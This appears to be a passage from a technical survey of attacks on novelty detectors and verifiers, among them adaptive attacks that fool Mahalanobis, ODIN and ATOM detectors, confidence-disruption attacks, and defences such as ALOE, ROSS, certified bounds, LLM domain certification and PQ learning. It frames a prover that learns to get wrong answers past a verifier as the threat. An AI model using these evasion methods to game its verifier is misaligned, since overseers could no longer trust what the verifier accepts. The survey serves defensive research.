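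Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. For each photograph, it computes 1,000 logits, one per ImageNet class, along with many other numbers that don't affect the classification. Together, these numbers determine the photograph exactly. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. They could pair almost any content with any set of logits this way, although the network was roughly as accurate as standard ones. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary network.

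The softmax and energy scores use only the logits, so they can't distinguish such a picture from the photograph whose logits it matches. A detector that uses other internal features could, if those features respond to the change.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. In their own test with two spheres, an input could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer of a network with 100% accuracy. A second classifier, trained on the numbers inside the network that the first one ignored, didn't have this weakness, so those numbers contained the missing information. They propose training the two classifiers against each other, so that the second can no longer predict the label from the ignored numbers and the first has to use all the evidence.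 Their proof that this works assumes that an attack doesn't make the ignored numbers more informative.

### Robustness can make a model less attentive

Some defences make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an input's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why and tested it with human labellers.

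Their explanation starts from the distance that defines the perturbation budget. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. Ordinary distances between images are not aligned in this sense, and neither are edit counts for proofs. Changing a few well-placed pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while a harmless sideways shift changes many pixels. A model trained with a small budget may therefore still react to harmless changes that exceed it. Training with a larger budget also teaches the model to ignore some changes that alter the true label.

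An aligned distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could classify every input perfectly by finding the nearest example. A detector whose measure of closeness to the training data always matched the true labels would therefore contain a perfect verifier, so building it would be no easier than judging correctness. A detector can be useful without meeting this standard, because it only has to flag most of the inputs that the verifier gets wrong.

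The researchers altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits. One program changed about 26 pixels per image on average, and another changed each pixel's brightness by up to 30% or 40% of its full range. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

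| Alteration | Images whose label changed, according to people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 30% brightness, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 30% brightness, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 40% brightness, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 40% brightness, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. It was guaranteed to label 87% of the standard test digits correctly under any brightness change of up to 40%. On the automatic alterations of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The guarantee was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the label.

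On the successful automatic alterations at 40%, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8–27% for five robust models. Developers had designed some of these robust models for other kinds of change. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved the robust models' agreement with people, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than the undefended network.

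### Images that people cannot recognise

Unlike these experiments, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested novelty detectors, using a reversed version of the usual attack. The reversed attack changes a picture by at least a set amount while keeping the model confident in the original picture's correct label. When that amount is large, the picture turns into coloured noise, and a person can't tell what it shows. The equivalent for a verifier would be accepting a correct proof after someone has scrambled it until it is unreadable.

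His main tests used CIFAR-10 and a standard image network, with each detector set to flag 5% of clean images. The network kept the original label for every altered image. The softmax and energy detectors flagged none of them, since the attack is designed to keep the network confident. The Mahalanobis score, which uses internal features, flagged all of them. It did so even at the smallest change tested, where people still recognised 88% of the images, so it was responding to the alteration and not to whether people could recognise the image.

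The human evidence is thin because it comes from only five people, who made 260 judgements. Their accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 8% on the most heavily altered ones, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Borji also used a second network as a stand-in for people. By that measure, altered MNIST digits stayed readable, so the gap between the model and people seems to apply to natural images rather than digits. The detectors split the same way on ten ImageNet classes as on CIFAR-10.

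He then gave the attacker knowledge of the Mahalanobis detector. The new attack on CIFAR-10 minimised

classification loss + λ × Mahalanobis distance,

while still keeping the picture at least the set distance from the original. Even with λ = 0.001, the share of images flagged dropped from 100% to 0%. The network still gave every image its original label, and the images were as heavily altered as before. A copy of the detector fitted to different data also flagged none, so the attacker needed to know what kind of detector it was but not its exact parameters.

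Other feature detectors did no better. One that used a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to withstand the attack, but Borji found that it also flagged 77% of new clean images. He had set its threshold using the same images he used to fit it. With a properly set threshold, it flagged none of the altered images. A detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of altered images when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker included it in the attack. On a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score flagged at most half of the altered images even before the attacker adapted.

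More encouragingly, a second network with a different design kept the original label for only about half of the heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, and for almost none of the most heavily altered ImageNet ones. Comparing two networks' answers might therefore expose this attack, unless the attacker optimises against both. But separate models can also make the same mistakes, as the MATH-500 judges did.

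### How much abstention narrows the attacker's options

Supporters of abstention can reply that a detector doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. Adding one can only remove acceptances, so it never gives the attacker more options. In the spheres experiment, for example, the network also confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere, and a perfect novelty detector would reject all of those. Only errors on the spheres themselves would remain, and these are extremely rare among random points but easy to find by searching.

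How much the detector helps therefore depends on how the attacker searches. If a prover only samples answers at random, it is enough to compare the share of its wrong answers accepted with and without the detector. If the detector cuts this share from 0.1% to 0.01%, the prover needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. Over 1,000 independent tries, the chance that at least one wrong answer is accepted falls from 63% to 9.5%. The comparison should also include a verifier that abstains equally often for another reason, such as low confidence, because part of the benefit may come from sending more answers to the more resource-intensive check.

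If the prover learns from its rewards, that ratio is not enough. A tester would have to train one prover against the verifier alone and another against both the verifier and the detector, give each the same number of tries, and then have someone check a sample of the accepted answers. The important figures are how long each prover takes to find its first false acceptance and what share of its accepted answers are wrong at the end of training. Borji's attack shows why the second prover has to train against the detector.

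The result also depends on what the attacker may do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask researchers to state what the attacker knows, which inputs it may submit and who moves first. Their categories range from changes nobody could notice to inputs with no restrictions. A prover facing a novelty detector is closest to their "non-suspicious input" category, where the attacker can submit anything that looks real. A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's inputs and learn to detect them, but a verifier used in training moves first.

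A tester could also find out why some wrong answers pass both the verifier and the detector by training a new classifier to distinguish them from ordinary training data. If the classifier succeeds on fresh examples, the errors were unfamiliar in a way the detector missed. If even a strong classifier fails, the errors are probably familiar, and improving the detector won't remove them.

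## From 2019: attacks on novelty detectors, and detectors built to withstand them

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input by accident or because an attacker has disguised it. The dogs that scored as familiar because their features resembled those of cats were accidental misses. Borji's attack started with familiar pictures and disguised them. Since 2019, researchers have also started with plainly unfamiliar inputs and asked how small a change will get them past a detector.

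### Two ways to attack a detector

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, distinguish inlier attacks, which slightly alter a familiar input so that the detector flags it, from outlier attacks, which slightly alter an unfamiliar input so that the detector passes it. In their example of a car that reads traffic signs, an inlier attack makes the detector reject a real stop sign, and the car may not stop. An outlier attack makes the detector pass a mailbox, which the classifier must then label as a traffic sign because it knows no other categories.

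For a verifier, an inlier attack sends a good answer to the slower check, which wastes time and could let an attacker flood the human readers. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a similar attack on a commercial content-moderation service. They took 30 images that the service had rated safe and altered them until it labelled them explicit, gory, suggestive or drug-related. They could only submit images and read the scores, and they needed about 3,000 queries on average.

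An outlier attack is more dangerous because the verifier then judges a kind of answer it was never trained to judge. Training also favors this attack, since a prover gains nothing from having a good answer flagged.

Chen and colleagues define a detector's worst-case error as

½ × (share of familiar inputs that some small change gets flagged + share of unfamiliar inputs that some small change gets passed).

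Experiments give only a lower bound on this error. The definition also assumes that a familiar input stays familiar after a small change, so an ideal detector would accept a stop sign that an attacker has slightly altered so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

### The first attacks

Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant, slightly alters the image to raise the network's confidence, and flags the image if confidence is still low. The second trains the classifier to give all classes nearly equal probabilities for artificial images that lie between them. The attack altered unfamiliar images until the network confidently assigned them to a randomly chosen class. This worked against both detectors because they flag only images with low confidence.

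The researchers set each detector's threshold to pass 95% of familiar images. Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of each kind of unfamiliar image.

| Unfamiliar images | ODIN missed (8/255) | ODIN missed (16/255) | Second detector missed (8/255) | Second detector missed (16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 69% | 97% | 46% | 48% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74% | 97% | 47% | 47% |
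| Internet photographs | 82% | 99% | 43% | 45% |
| Handwritten digits | 73% | Almost 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4% | 21% | 22% |

The second detector may be less robust than it seems, because the attack on it must have failed to find changes that would have worked. Its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when the researchers put no limit on the changes, which would let an attacker simply replace the image with a familiar one. The researchers suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information. ODIN's good result on noise wasn't reliable either, since almost all the altered noise images got past it with a different network.

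Making the classifier robust didn't solve the problem. Against a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the attack at 8/255 moved 23% of CIFAR-10 images, 55% of the VOC12 photographs and 88% of the noise images into the chosen class. The resistance the network had learned on familiar images carried over poorly to unfamiliar ones.

Much smaller changes can be enough to fool a detector. Chen and colleagues ran a ten-step attack that could change each colour value by at most 1/255. One target was a detector trained with outlier exposure, which uses a large collection of outside images. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the detector's false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images it passed as familiar, by about 96 percentage points.

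### Training on altered outliers

Chen and colleagues extended adversarial training to outliers in a method called ALOE. At every training step, an attacker alters both the familiar images and a set of outside images. The network then minimises

(loss on the true label for the worst change to a familiar image) + λ × (distance from equal probabilities for the worst change to an outside image).

With ten classes, the second term trains the network to give each class a 10% probability everywhere near an outside image. ALOE's reported improvement in AUROC under attack was up to 58 points on CIFAR-10 and 47 on CIFAR-100.

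Most outlier images are easy to recognise, so the network learns little from them. The same group's *ATOM* (2020) therefore selects outliers close to the detector's current boundary and trains on altered versions of them. The network has an extra class for outliers, and the goal is a margin wide enough that a small change can't move an outlier across it.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested these and other detectors. They argued that earlier tests had used changes that were too small or had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Their attack followed the gradient of each detector's score, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors, averaged over eight unfamiliar image sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

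| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, softmax score | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, softmax score | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD (the audit's own method) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

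The best detector on ordinary images ranked every pair wrongly when the attacker altered both the familiar and unfamiliar images. This test, shown in the last column, is the harshest because the attacker can move the two sets of images towards each other, which effectively doubles the attack budget. The column for altered unfamiliar images matters more for a verifier that must avoid false acceptances. ALOE and ATOM were close to guessing there too. On CIFAR-100, however, ATOM reached 0.728 in that column, almost as high as ATD's 0.739. ATOM fell to 0.089 when the attacker altered the familiar images, but that weakness would be less serious in a verifier than in a car.

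The audit also found that the detector OSAD had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted its classifier, but 0.544 when the attack targeted its detection score. *HALO* (2025) therefore uses a separate attack for each detector, targeting ATD's familiarity score and the probability of ATOM's extra class.

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) combines several sources of outliers. An adversarially trained classifier turns each image into features. A generator produces fake features meant to pass as familiar, and a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. The discriminator also trains on altered CIFAR-10 images and altered photographs of food, which serve as real outliers. When the researchers replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, the AUROC on altered unfamiliar images fell from 0.862 to 0.147.

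So the best detector in the audit got much of its robustness from a robust classifier. This loosely matches Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers, although his theorem only covers attacks that start from familiar inputs. ATD also shows that defending against one of the two attacks can weaken the defense against the other. In a two-dimensional example, training on altered familiar points widened the region that the discriminator accepts, while training on altered outliers narrowed it. A wider region makes it harder to cause false alarms but easier to get disguised outliers accepted.

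### Embeddings that return to a stable point

Another approach is meant to make the network undo small changes. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) present one such detector, AROS, in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. AROS uses an image's features as the starting point of a differential equation and follows the solution until it settles at a stable point. Training gives familiar and unfamiliar features different stable points. Since real outliers may be unavailable, the method samples artificial ones from sparse regions around the familiar features.

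In the simplest stable system, *dz*/*dt* = −*z*, a feature's distance from the stable point shrinks by a factor of *e* in each unit of time. A displacement of 1 shrinks to about 0.05 after three units. But if the attacker has pushed the features far enough to settle at the other stable point, the same process carries them the rest of the way there, and the detector gives the wrong verdict.

Mirzaei and Mathis report that AROS raised the AUROC under attack at 8/255 from 0.378 to 0.801 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. This is impressive because the two sets look so similar. But Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* that some software for solving differential equations hides the gradients that common attacks follow. Their stable classifiers resisted a standard gradient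 attack but not one that worked without gradients, so detectors built this way need tests with both kinds of attack.

### Sharpness-aware training

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, blame part of the problem on adversarial training itself, which can leave the network in a state where a small change to its weights greatly increases the loss. Their method, SaGD, looks for weights θ that make

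max over small δ of *L*(θ + δ) − *L*(θ)

small, where *L* is the training loss and δ is a change to the weights, not to the image. At each step, the optimiser first moves to the worst nearby weights and uses the gradient there to update the original ones. The network places images in two curved spaces, and the detector flags an image if its *k*-th nearest training image is too far away. SaGD trains on altered familiar images and needs no outliers.

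With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other datasets as the unfamiliar data, SaGD's AUROC was 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under a ten-step gradient attack at 8/255. It averaged 0.948 over clean images and five kinds of attack, compared with 0.874 for ATD. Under an ensemble of stronger attacks, SaGD's AUROC was 0.930.

These numbers are hard to compare with the audit's. The SaGD paper used standard attacks on classifiers, and none of those listed targets the nearest-neighbour distance its detector relies on. One is called "adaptive", but this refers to how it adjusts its step size. In the paper's tests, the gradient attack left ATOM with an AUROC of 0.726, whereas the audit's attack on ATOM's own score cut it to 0.067 at the same budget. The test images differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

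On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was slightly higher under four of the five attacks than on unaltered images. Results under attacks that improve a detector's performance are weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker trying to defeat it. The benefit of training also depended on the attack used. When the researchers trained SaGD with a common gradient attack instead of their preferred one, its AUROC was 0.95 under one type of attack but only 0.60 on clean images.

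### Smoothing a detector with noise

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduced ROSS, which requires no retraining. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an existing familiarity score for each. It then takes the median score *m* and the scores' median distance from it, *s*. The idea is that a familiar image should keep a high score under noise, while an unfamiliar image's score should fluctuate.

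Stability alone is a poor guide, because some very unfamiliar images have steadily low scores. ROSS therefore rewards stability only above a threshold *t*, which 95% of familiar images exceed:

score = min(*t*, *m*) + max(0, *m* − *t*) × (1 + λ/*s*).

Suppose *t* = 0.6 and λ = 0.05. An image with a median of 0.8 scores 1.0 if *s* is 0.05 and 1.8 if *s* is 0.01. An image with a median of 0.5 scores 0.5 however stable it is.

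Stoica and colleagues used the gradient of the original score to attack in both directions. The table gives AUROCs for the outlier attack, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. ROSS and an earlier method, PRO, start from the same score, which measures how close an image is to the boundaries between classes.

| Familiar data and detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original score | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 |
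| CIFAR-10, with PRO | 0.749 | 0.476 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-10, with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 |
| CIFAR-100, original score | 0.512 | 0.304 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-100, with PRO | 0.508 | 0.284 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-100, with ROSS | 0.654 | 0.585 | 0.447 |

Without an attack, ROSS's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.866. PRO searches near each image for changes that lower the image's score, because the scores of unfamiliar images tend to drop further. This helps against an inlier attack, which also lowers scores. At an attack strength of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PRO's AUROC was 0.541 under an inlier attack but 0.196 under an outlier attack. Testing only inlier attacks would have missed PRO's weakness to outlier attacks, which matters most to a verifier.

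More noise makes ROSS harder to attack but also hides the differences it needs to detect. With a different base score, the noise level had the following effect on CIFAR-10:

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outlier attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

ROSS's main results come from an attack that ignores the noise and the stability bonus. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, using five copies and a budget of 4/255. It did worse than the simpler attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They argue that the original score gives an attacker more precise gradients when the noise is small. That may be true, but the adaptive attack could also have been poorly tuned, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

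Median smoothing can provably limit how far an attack raises the median score. If an attacker moves an image by a distance *d* and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new median can't exceed the percentile of the original scores that lies *d*/σ standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 1.74. If σ = 0.1 on the same scale, this is more than 17 standard deviations, so the bound allows almost any score. The only evidence for ROSS's robustness to changes of this size therefore comes from the attacks tried so far.

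### Certified detectors

For a certified detector, researchers prove that no successful attack exists instead of searching for one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) developed such a detector in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. They used interval bound propagation, which starts with the full range of values an attacker could give each pixel, then calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer.

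Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest possible value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and its largest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. After a ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.9, which becomes an input range for the next layer. At the end, this gives an upper bound *u*ₖⱼ on how far the logit for class *k* can exceed the logit for class *j*. The confidence in class *k* then can't exceed

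1 / (1 + Σ *e*^−*u*ₖⱼ),

with the sum over all the other classes. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, the confidence is at most about 15%. If the limit is 3, the bound rises to 69%.

During training, the method reduces this bound around a large set of outside images. At test time, one can compute it for any unfamiliar image. If the bound is below the detector's threshold, no change within the attacker's budget can get that image past the detector.

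But the guarantee applies to one starting image at a time. If the bounds are low on a test set of house numbers, they may still be high on images from another source. The proof also doesn't prevent inlier attacks, because it only limits confidence around unfamiliar images. Finally, the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. If two units always rise and fall together, their difference may be constant, but the method treats them as varying independently within their ranges. These errors accumulate over many layers, which makes large networks hard to certify.

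An outlier may closely resemble a familiar image, and forcing low confidence everywhere around it could damage the classifier's performance on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore offer versions of their method that minimise the worst-case bound only for the easier outliers in each batch and train on the harder ones unaltered. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255.

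They reported that such guarantees were possible without much loss of accuracy. A year later, the same three researchers described the method as hard to train and said that it significantly limited accuracy. Their new version, in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), gives the two jobs to separate networks. An ordinary classifier predicts the label, and a small certified network estimates the probability *r* that the input is familiar. For *K* classes, the system combines them as

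*p*(*y* | *x*) = *r* × *p*(*y* | *x*, familiar) + (1 − *r*)/*K*.

The classifier's confidence can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*. If *r* provably stays below 0.2 around some image, a ten-class system can't be more than 28% confident, even if the attacker completely fools the classifier. The classifier can be large and accurate because the proof doesn't depend on it. But the small certified network must recognise the image as unfamiliar by itself, and the guarantee is weak wherever it can't. The same paper broke two published defences with better attacks, which supports the case for certificates.

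### A bound for language models

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) limit a language model's output rather than its input, because an attacker can send it any prompt. They want to guarantee that a customer-service bot, for example, almost never writes about an unrelated subject, whatever the user types.

Their method uses a large language model *L* and a small one *G*. The small model has trained only on text from the permitted domain and never sees the prompt. Write *L*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the large model answers prompt *x* with text *y*, and *G*(*y*) for the probability that the small model assigns to *y*. The system then works as follows:

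1. Draw an answer *y* from the large model.
2. Release it if *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*), where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in *y* and *k* is a constant.
3. Otherwise, draw again. After *T* failed attempts, abstain.

The bound follows in two steps. On any single attempt, the chance of drawing and releasing a particular *y* is either zero or *L*(*y* | *x*), and in the second case the release rule caps it at 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*). There are at most *T* attempts, so

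probability of releasing *y* ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

The prompt *x* doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including those an attacker has optimised. Suppose *k* = 4, *T* = 3 and the small model gives a 50-token answer on a forbidden subject a probability of 2^−500. The chance of releasing that answer is then at most 3 × 2^−300. If the large model gives the answer a high probability, the system is more likely to reject it. A suitable answer with a probability of 2^−150 under the small model and 2^−50 under the large one passes, because the ratio of 2^100 is below the limit of 2^200.

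Even if each forbidden answer is very unlikely, the chance of getting any one of them may not be small. Suppose the small model gives all forbidden 50-token answers a combined probability of one in a billion. Adding up their bounds multiplies this by 3 × 2^200, and the total is so far above 1 that it rules nothing out. The bounds therefore allow an attacker who would accept any forbidden answer a much higher chance of success than one who needs a particular answer.

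The bound also does not measure correctness. If the small model assigns equal probability to a right answer and a wrong one of the same length, their bounds are identical. A medical bot that should recommend 5 mg of a drug could recommend 50 mg in otherwise identical words, and both sentences would be within the domain. The rule can also reject a correct answer that contains an unusual name or number from the prompt, because the small model is not given the prompt and may assign the answer a very low probability. Domain certification is therefore a strong defence against answers on the wrong subject, but it does not address a prover that writes wrong answers on the right one.

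### Attacks that leave the label alone

Many verifiers abstain when their confidence is low, and an attacker can corrupt that confidence without changing any verdicts. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed this for image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack slightly alters each image, without changing the predicted label, so that the classifier becomes less confident if the label is right and more confident if it is wrong.

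Suppose a classifier would label 80 of 100 images correctly, but it abstains on the 20 with the lowest confidence. If 12 of those 20 labels were wrong, 8 errors remain among the 80 accepted labels, a rate of 10%. After a fully successful attack, the 20 wrong labels have the highest confidence, and the classifier abstains on 20 correct ones. The error rate among the accepted labels is now 25%, higher than the 20% it would be without abstaining. The classifier's overall accuracy is still 80%, so someone who measured only that would not notice the attack.

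Galil and El-Yaniv found that tiny changes to ImageNet images severely damaged confidence estimates. They attacked softmax confidence, ensembles, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a network trained specifically to abstain. One version of the attack required no knowledge of the target network. The attack does require knowing which labels are right, but a prover that has deliberately written a wrong answer has that information. Such a prover also needs only half of the attack, because it can leave correct answers alone and raise the verifier's confidence in wrong ones.

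Later attacks had a wider range of goals. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes attacks that make a classifier overconfident, underconfident or as badly calibrated as possible, again without changing its labels. Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives worst-case bounds on how far such attacks can distort it. Both papers study confidence computed from a classifier's outputs, which may behave differently from confidence that a language model states in words.

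### Near outliers and larger changes

Detectors are now hardest to fool when the unfamiliar input is plainly different from the training data and the attacker can change it only slightly. ROSS did much worse under outlier attacks as the perturbation budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. The certificates for CIFAR-10 cover a budget near 2/255, and they are easiest to obtain for outliers that a small network can recognise.

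Near outliers are harder to protect against because they are closer to the familiar data. If an attacker is allowed to change an unfamiliar input enough to make it identical to a familiar one, no detector can tell them apart. Most pairs of photographs differ in pixel values by much more than the attacker is allowed to change, so the usual failures come from what the network has learned, and better training could reduce them.

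Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's approach works only when the training outliers closely resemble those the detector will meet, which they rarely do. *RODEO* (2025) proposes that training outliers should be varied and close to the familiar data, but different in meaning. It generates such outliers and reports a significant improvement under attack. AROS's result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is further evidence that progress on near outliers is possible, if the result holds under attacks that don't depend on gradients.

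The last of RODEO's conditions is the hardest to meet for written answers. Someone building a detector can generate a picture that is close to a cat but clearly not one, and anyone can confirm it. She can't generate a nearly valid but clearly invalid proof without knowing where it goes wrong, and the detector was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

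## From 2020: what learning theory guarantees when test inputs are arbitrary

Most of the detectors in the previous section assume that an attacker changes an input only slightly, but a prover writes its answers from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that a learner can keep its errors low on arbitrary test inputs if it may abstain and can see the unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to judge.

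Their examples show how large the changes can be. A system trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans may miss signs of COVID-19 because its training data contained none. Spammers get explicit images past filters by pasting a large, clearly visible coloured rectangle over part of the picture.

### PQ learning

A PQ learner receives *n* labelled examples from a distribution *P* and *n* unlabelled inputs from another distribution *Q*. One fixed rule *f* gives the right label everywhere, and it belongs to a class of rules that the learner knows. The learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. For every *P*, *Q* and *f*, with probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

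(share of *P* on which it abstains) + (share of *Q* that it labels wrongly) ≤ ε.

For a verifier, *P* would be the source of the training answers and *Q* the prover.

The first term counts abstentions on *P* because *Q* may be entirely foreign, in which case the learner should abstain on all of it. But the abstention rate on *Q* can exceed the rate on *P* by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of inputs. If 70% of a prover's answers come from *P* and it writes the other 30% in some new way, this distance is at most 0.3, so the verifier abstains on at most 30% of the prover's answers, plus ε.

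Without abstention, no such guarantee is possible. If *P* always produces the same input, the training labels contain no information about any other.

An example shows why the learner also needs unlabelled test inputs. Suppose an input is a number, and its label is positive exactly when it falls within some unknown interval. The learner has 10,000 training inputs, all negative. They divide the line into 10,001 gaps, and the positive interval, if there is one, must lie inside a single gap. Without the test inputs, the learner has to choose in advance where to answer. It can't abstain in every gap, because new inputs from *P* fall in the gaps too, so it must answer in some of them. An adversary can then put the positive interval in one of those gaps and all the test inputs inside that interval, which makes every answer wrong.

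A learner with 10,000 test inputs can count how many fall in each gap. Suppose it abstains in every gap that contains more than 100 of them and answers "negative" everywhere else. It then makes at most 100 errors, because the positive interval is inside one gap. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each, and an average gap covers about 0.01% of *P*, so the learner abstains on about 1% of *P*. If an adversary fills the widest gaps, that share rises to about 5.6%.

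| Most test inputs allowed in a gap | Errors, at most | Gaps given up, at most | Share of *P* given up, for average gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 909 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9 | 0.1% |

Cutting the errors by a factor of ten causes about ten times as many needless abstentions. The two are equal when the limit is about √*n*, and both are then about 1/√*n*, which is why the PQ learning rate has a square root.

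### One error, repeated

Counting also stops an adversary who finds one error and repeats it. Each copy may look ordinary, but together they form a suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and picked one misclassified image of each letter. They then made 3,000 near-copies of each image by changing a single pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. These copies made up half the test set.

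SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier at the time, abstained on 24% of this test set, barely more than the 21% on ordinary letters. A more robust classifier of the same kind would also have failed, because it decides where to abstain without using the test inputs, so an adversary can repeat any input that it accepts and misclassifies. The researchers' own detector was a simple one, a second network trained to distinguish the unlabelled training images from the test images. It abstained on any image that clearly belonged to the test set, and achieved low error with few abstentions on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet did well on a natural test that mixed lower- and upper-case letters, with an error rate of 0.8% and abstentions on 46% of the images.

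PQ learning limits how often a prover can benefit from errors, but a prover that needs only one false acceptance can still succeed. With ε at 1% and 10,000 answers, the guarantee permits up to 100 errors.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron extends the counting of gaps to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier *h* that makes as few errors as possible on the labelled examples. If the true rule is in the class, *h* makes none.
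2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use *h* on everything that remains.

Step 2 needs only a normal training procedure and an artificial data set. The data set contains *n* + 1 copies of each training input with the label from *h*, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label. Step 2 requires the rule that makes the fewest errors on these data. Because of the extra copies, disagreeing with *h* on even one training input adds more errors than the rule could avoid on all the test inputs.

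The algorithm can't stop while *h* is wrong about more than a share ε of the test inputs, because the true rule would disagree with *h* often enough to trigger another round. The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2 because it agrees with *h* on every training input. The algorithm also limits needless abstentions. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and no round rejects a training input. The rejected region is therefore defined by a few simple rules and contains no training inputs, so it is unlikely to contain many new inputs from *P*.

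Like the KWIK learner, Rejectron abstains when plausible rules disagree. In the exam example, it would answer for the script with 98 marks, however rare such marks are. It would abstain on scripts with 50 marks only if they made up more than a fraction ε of the test set.

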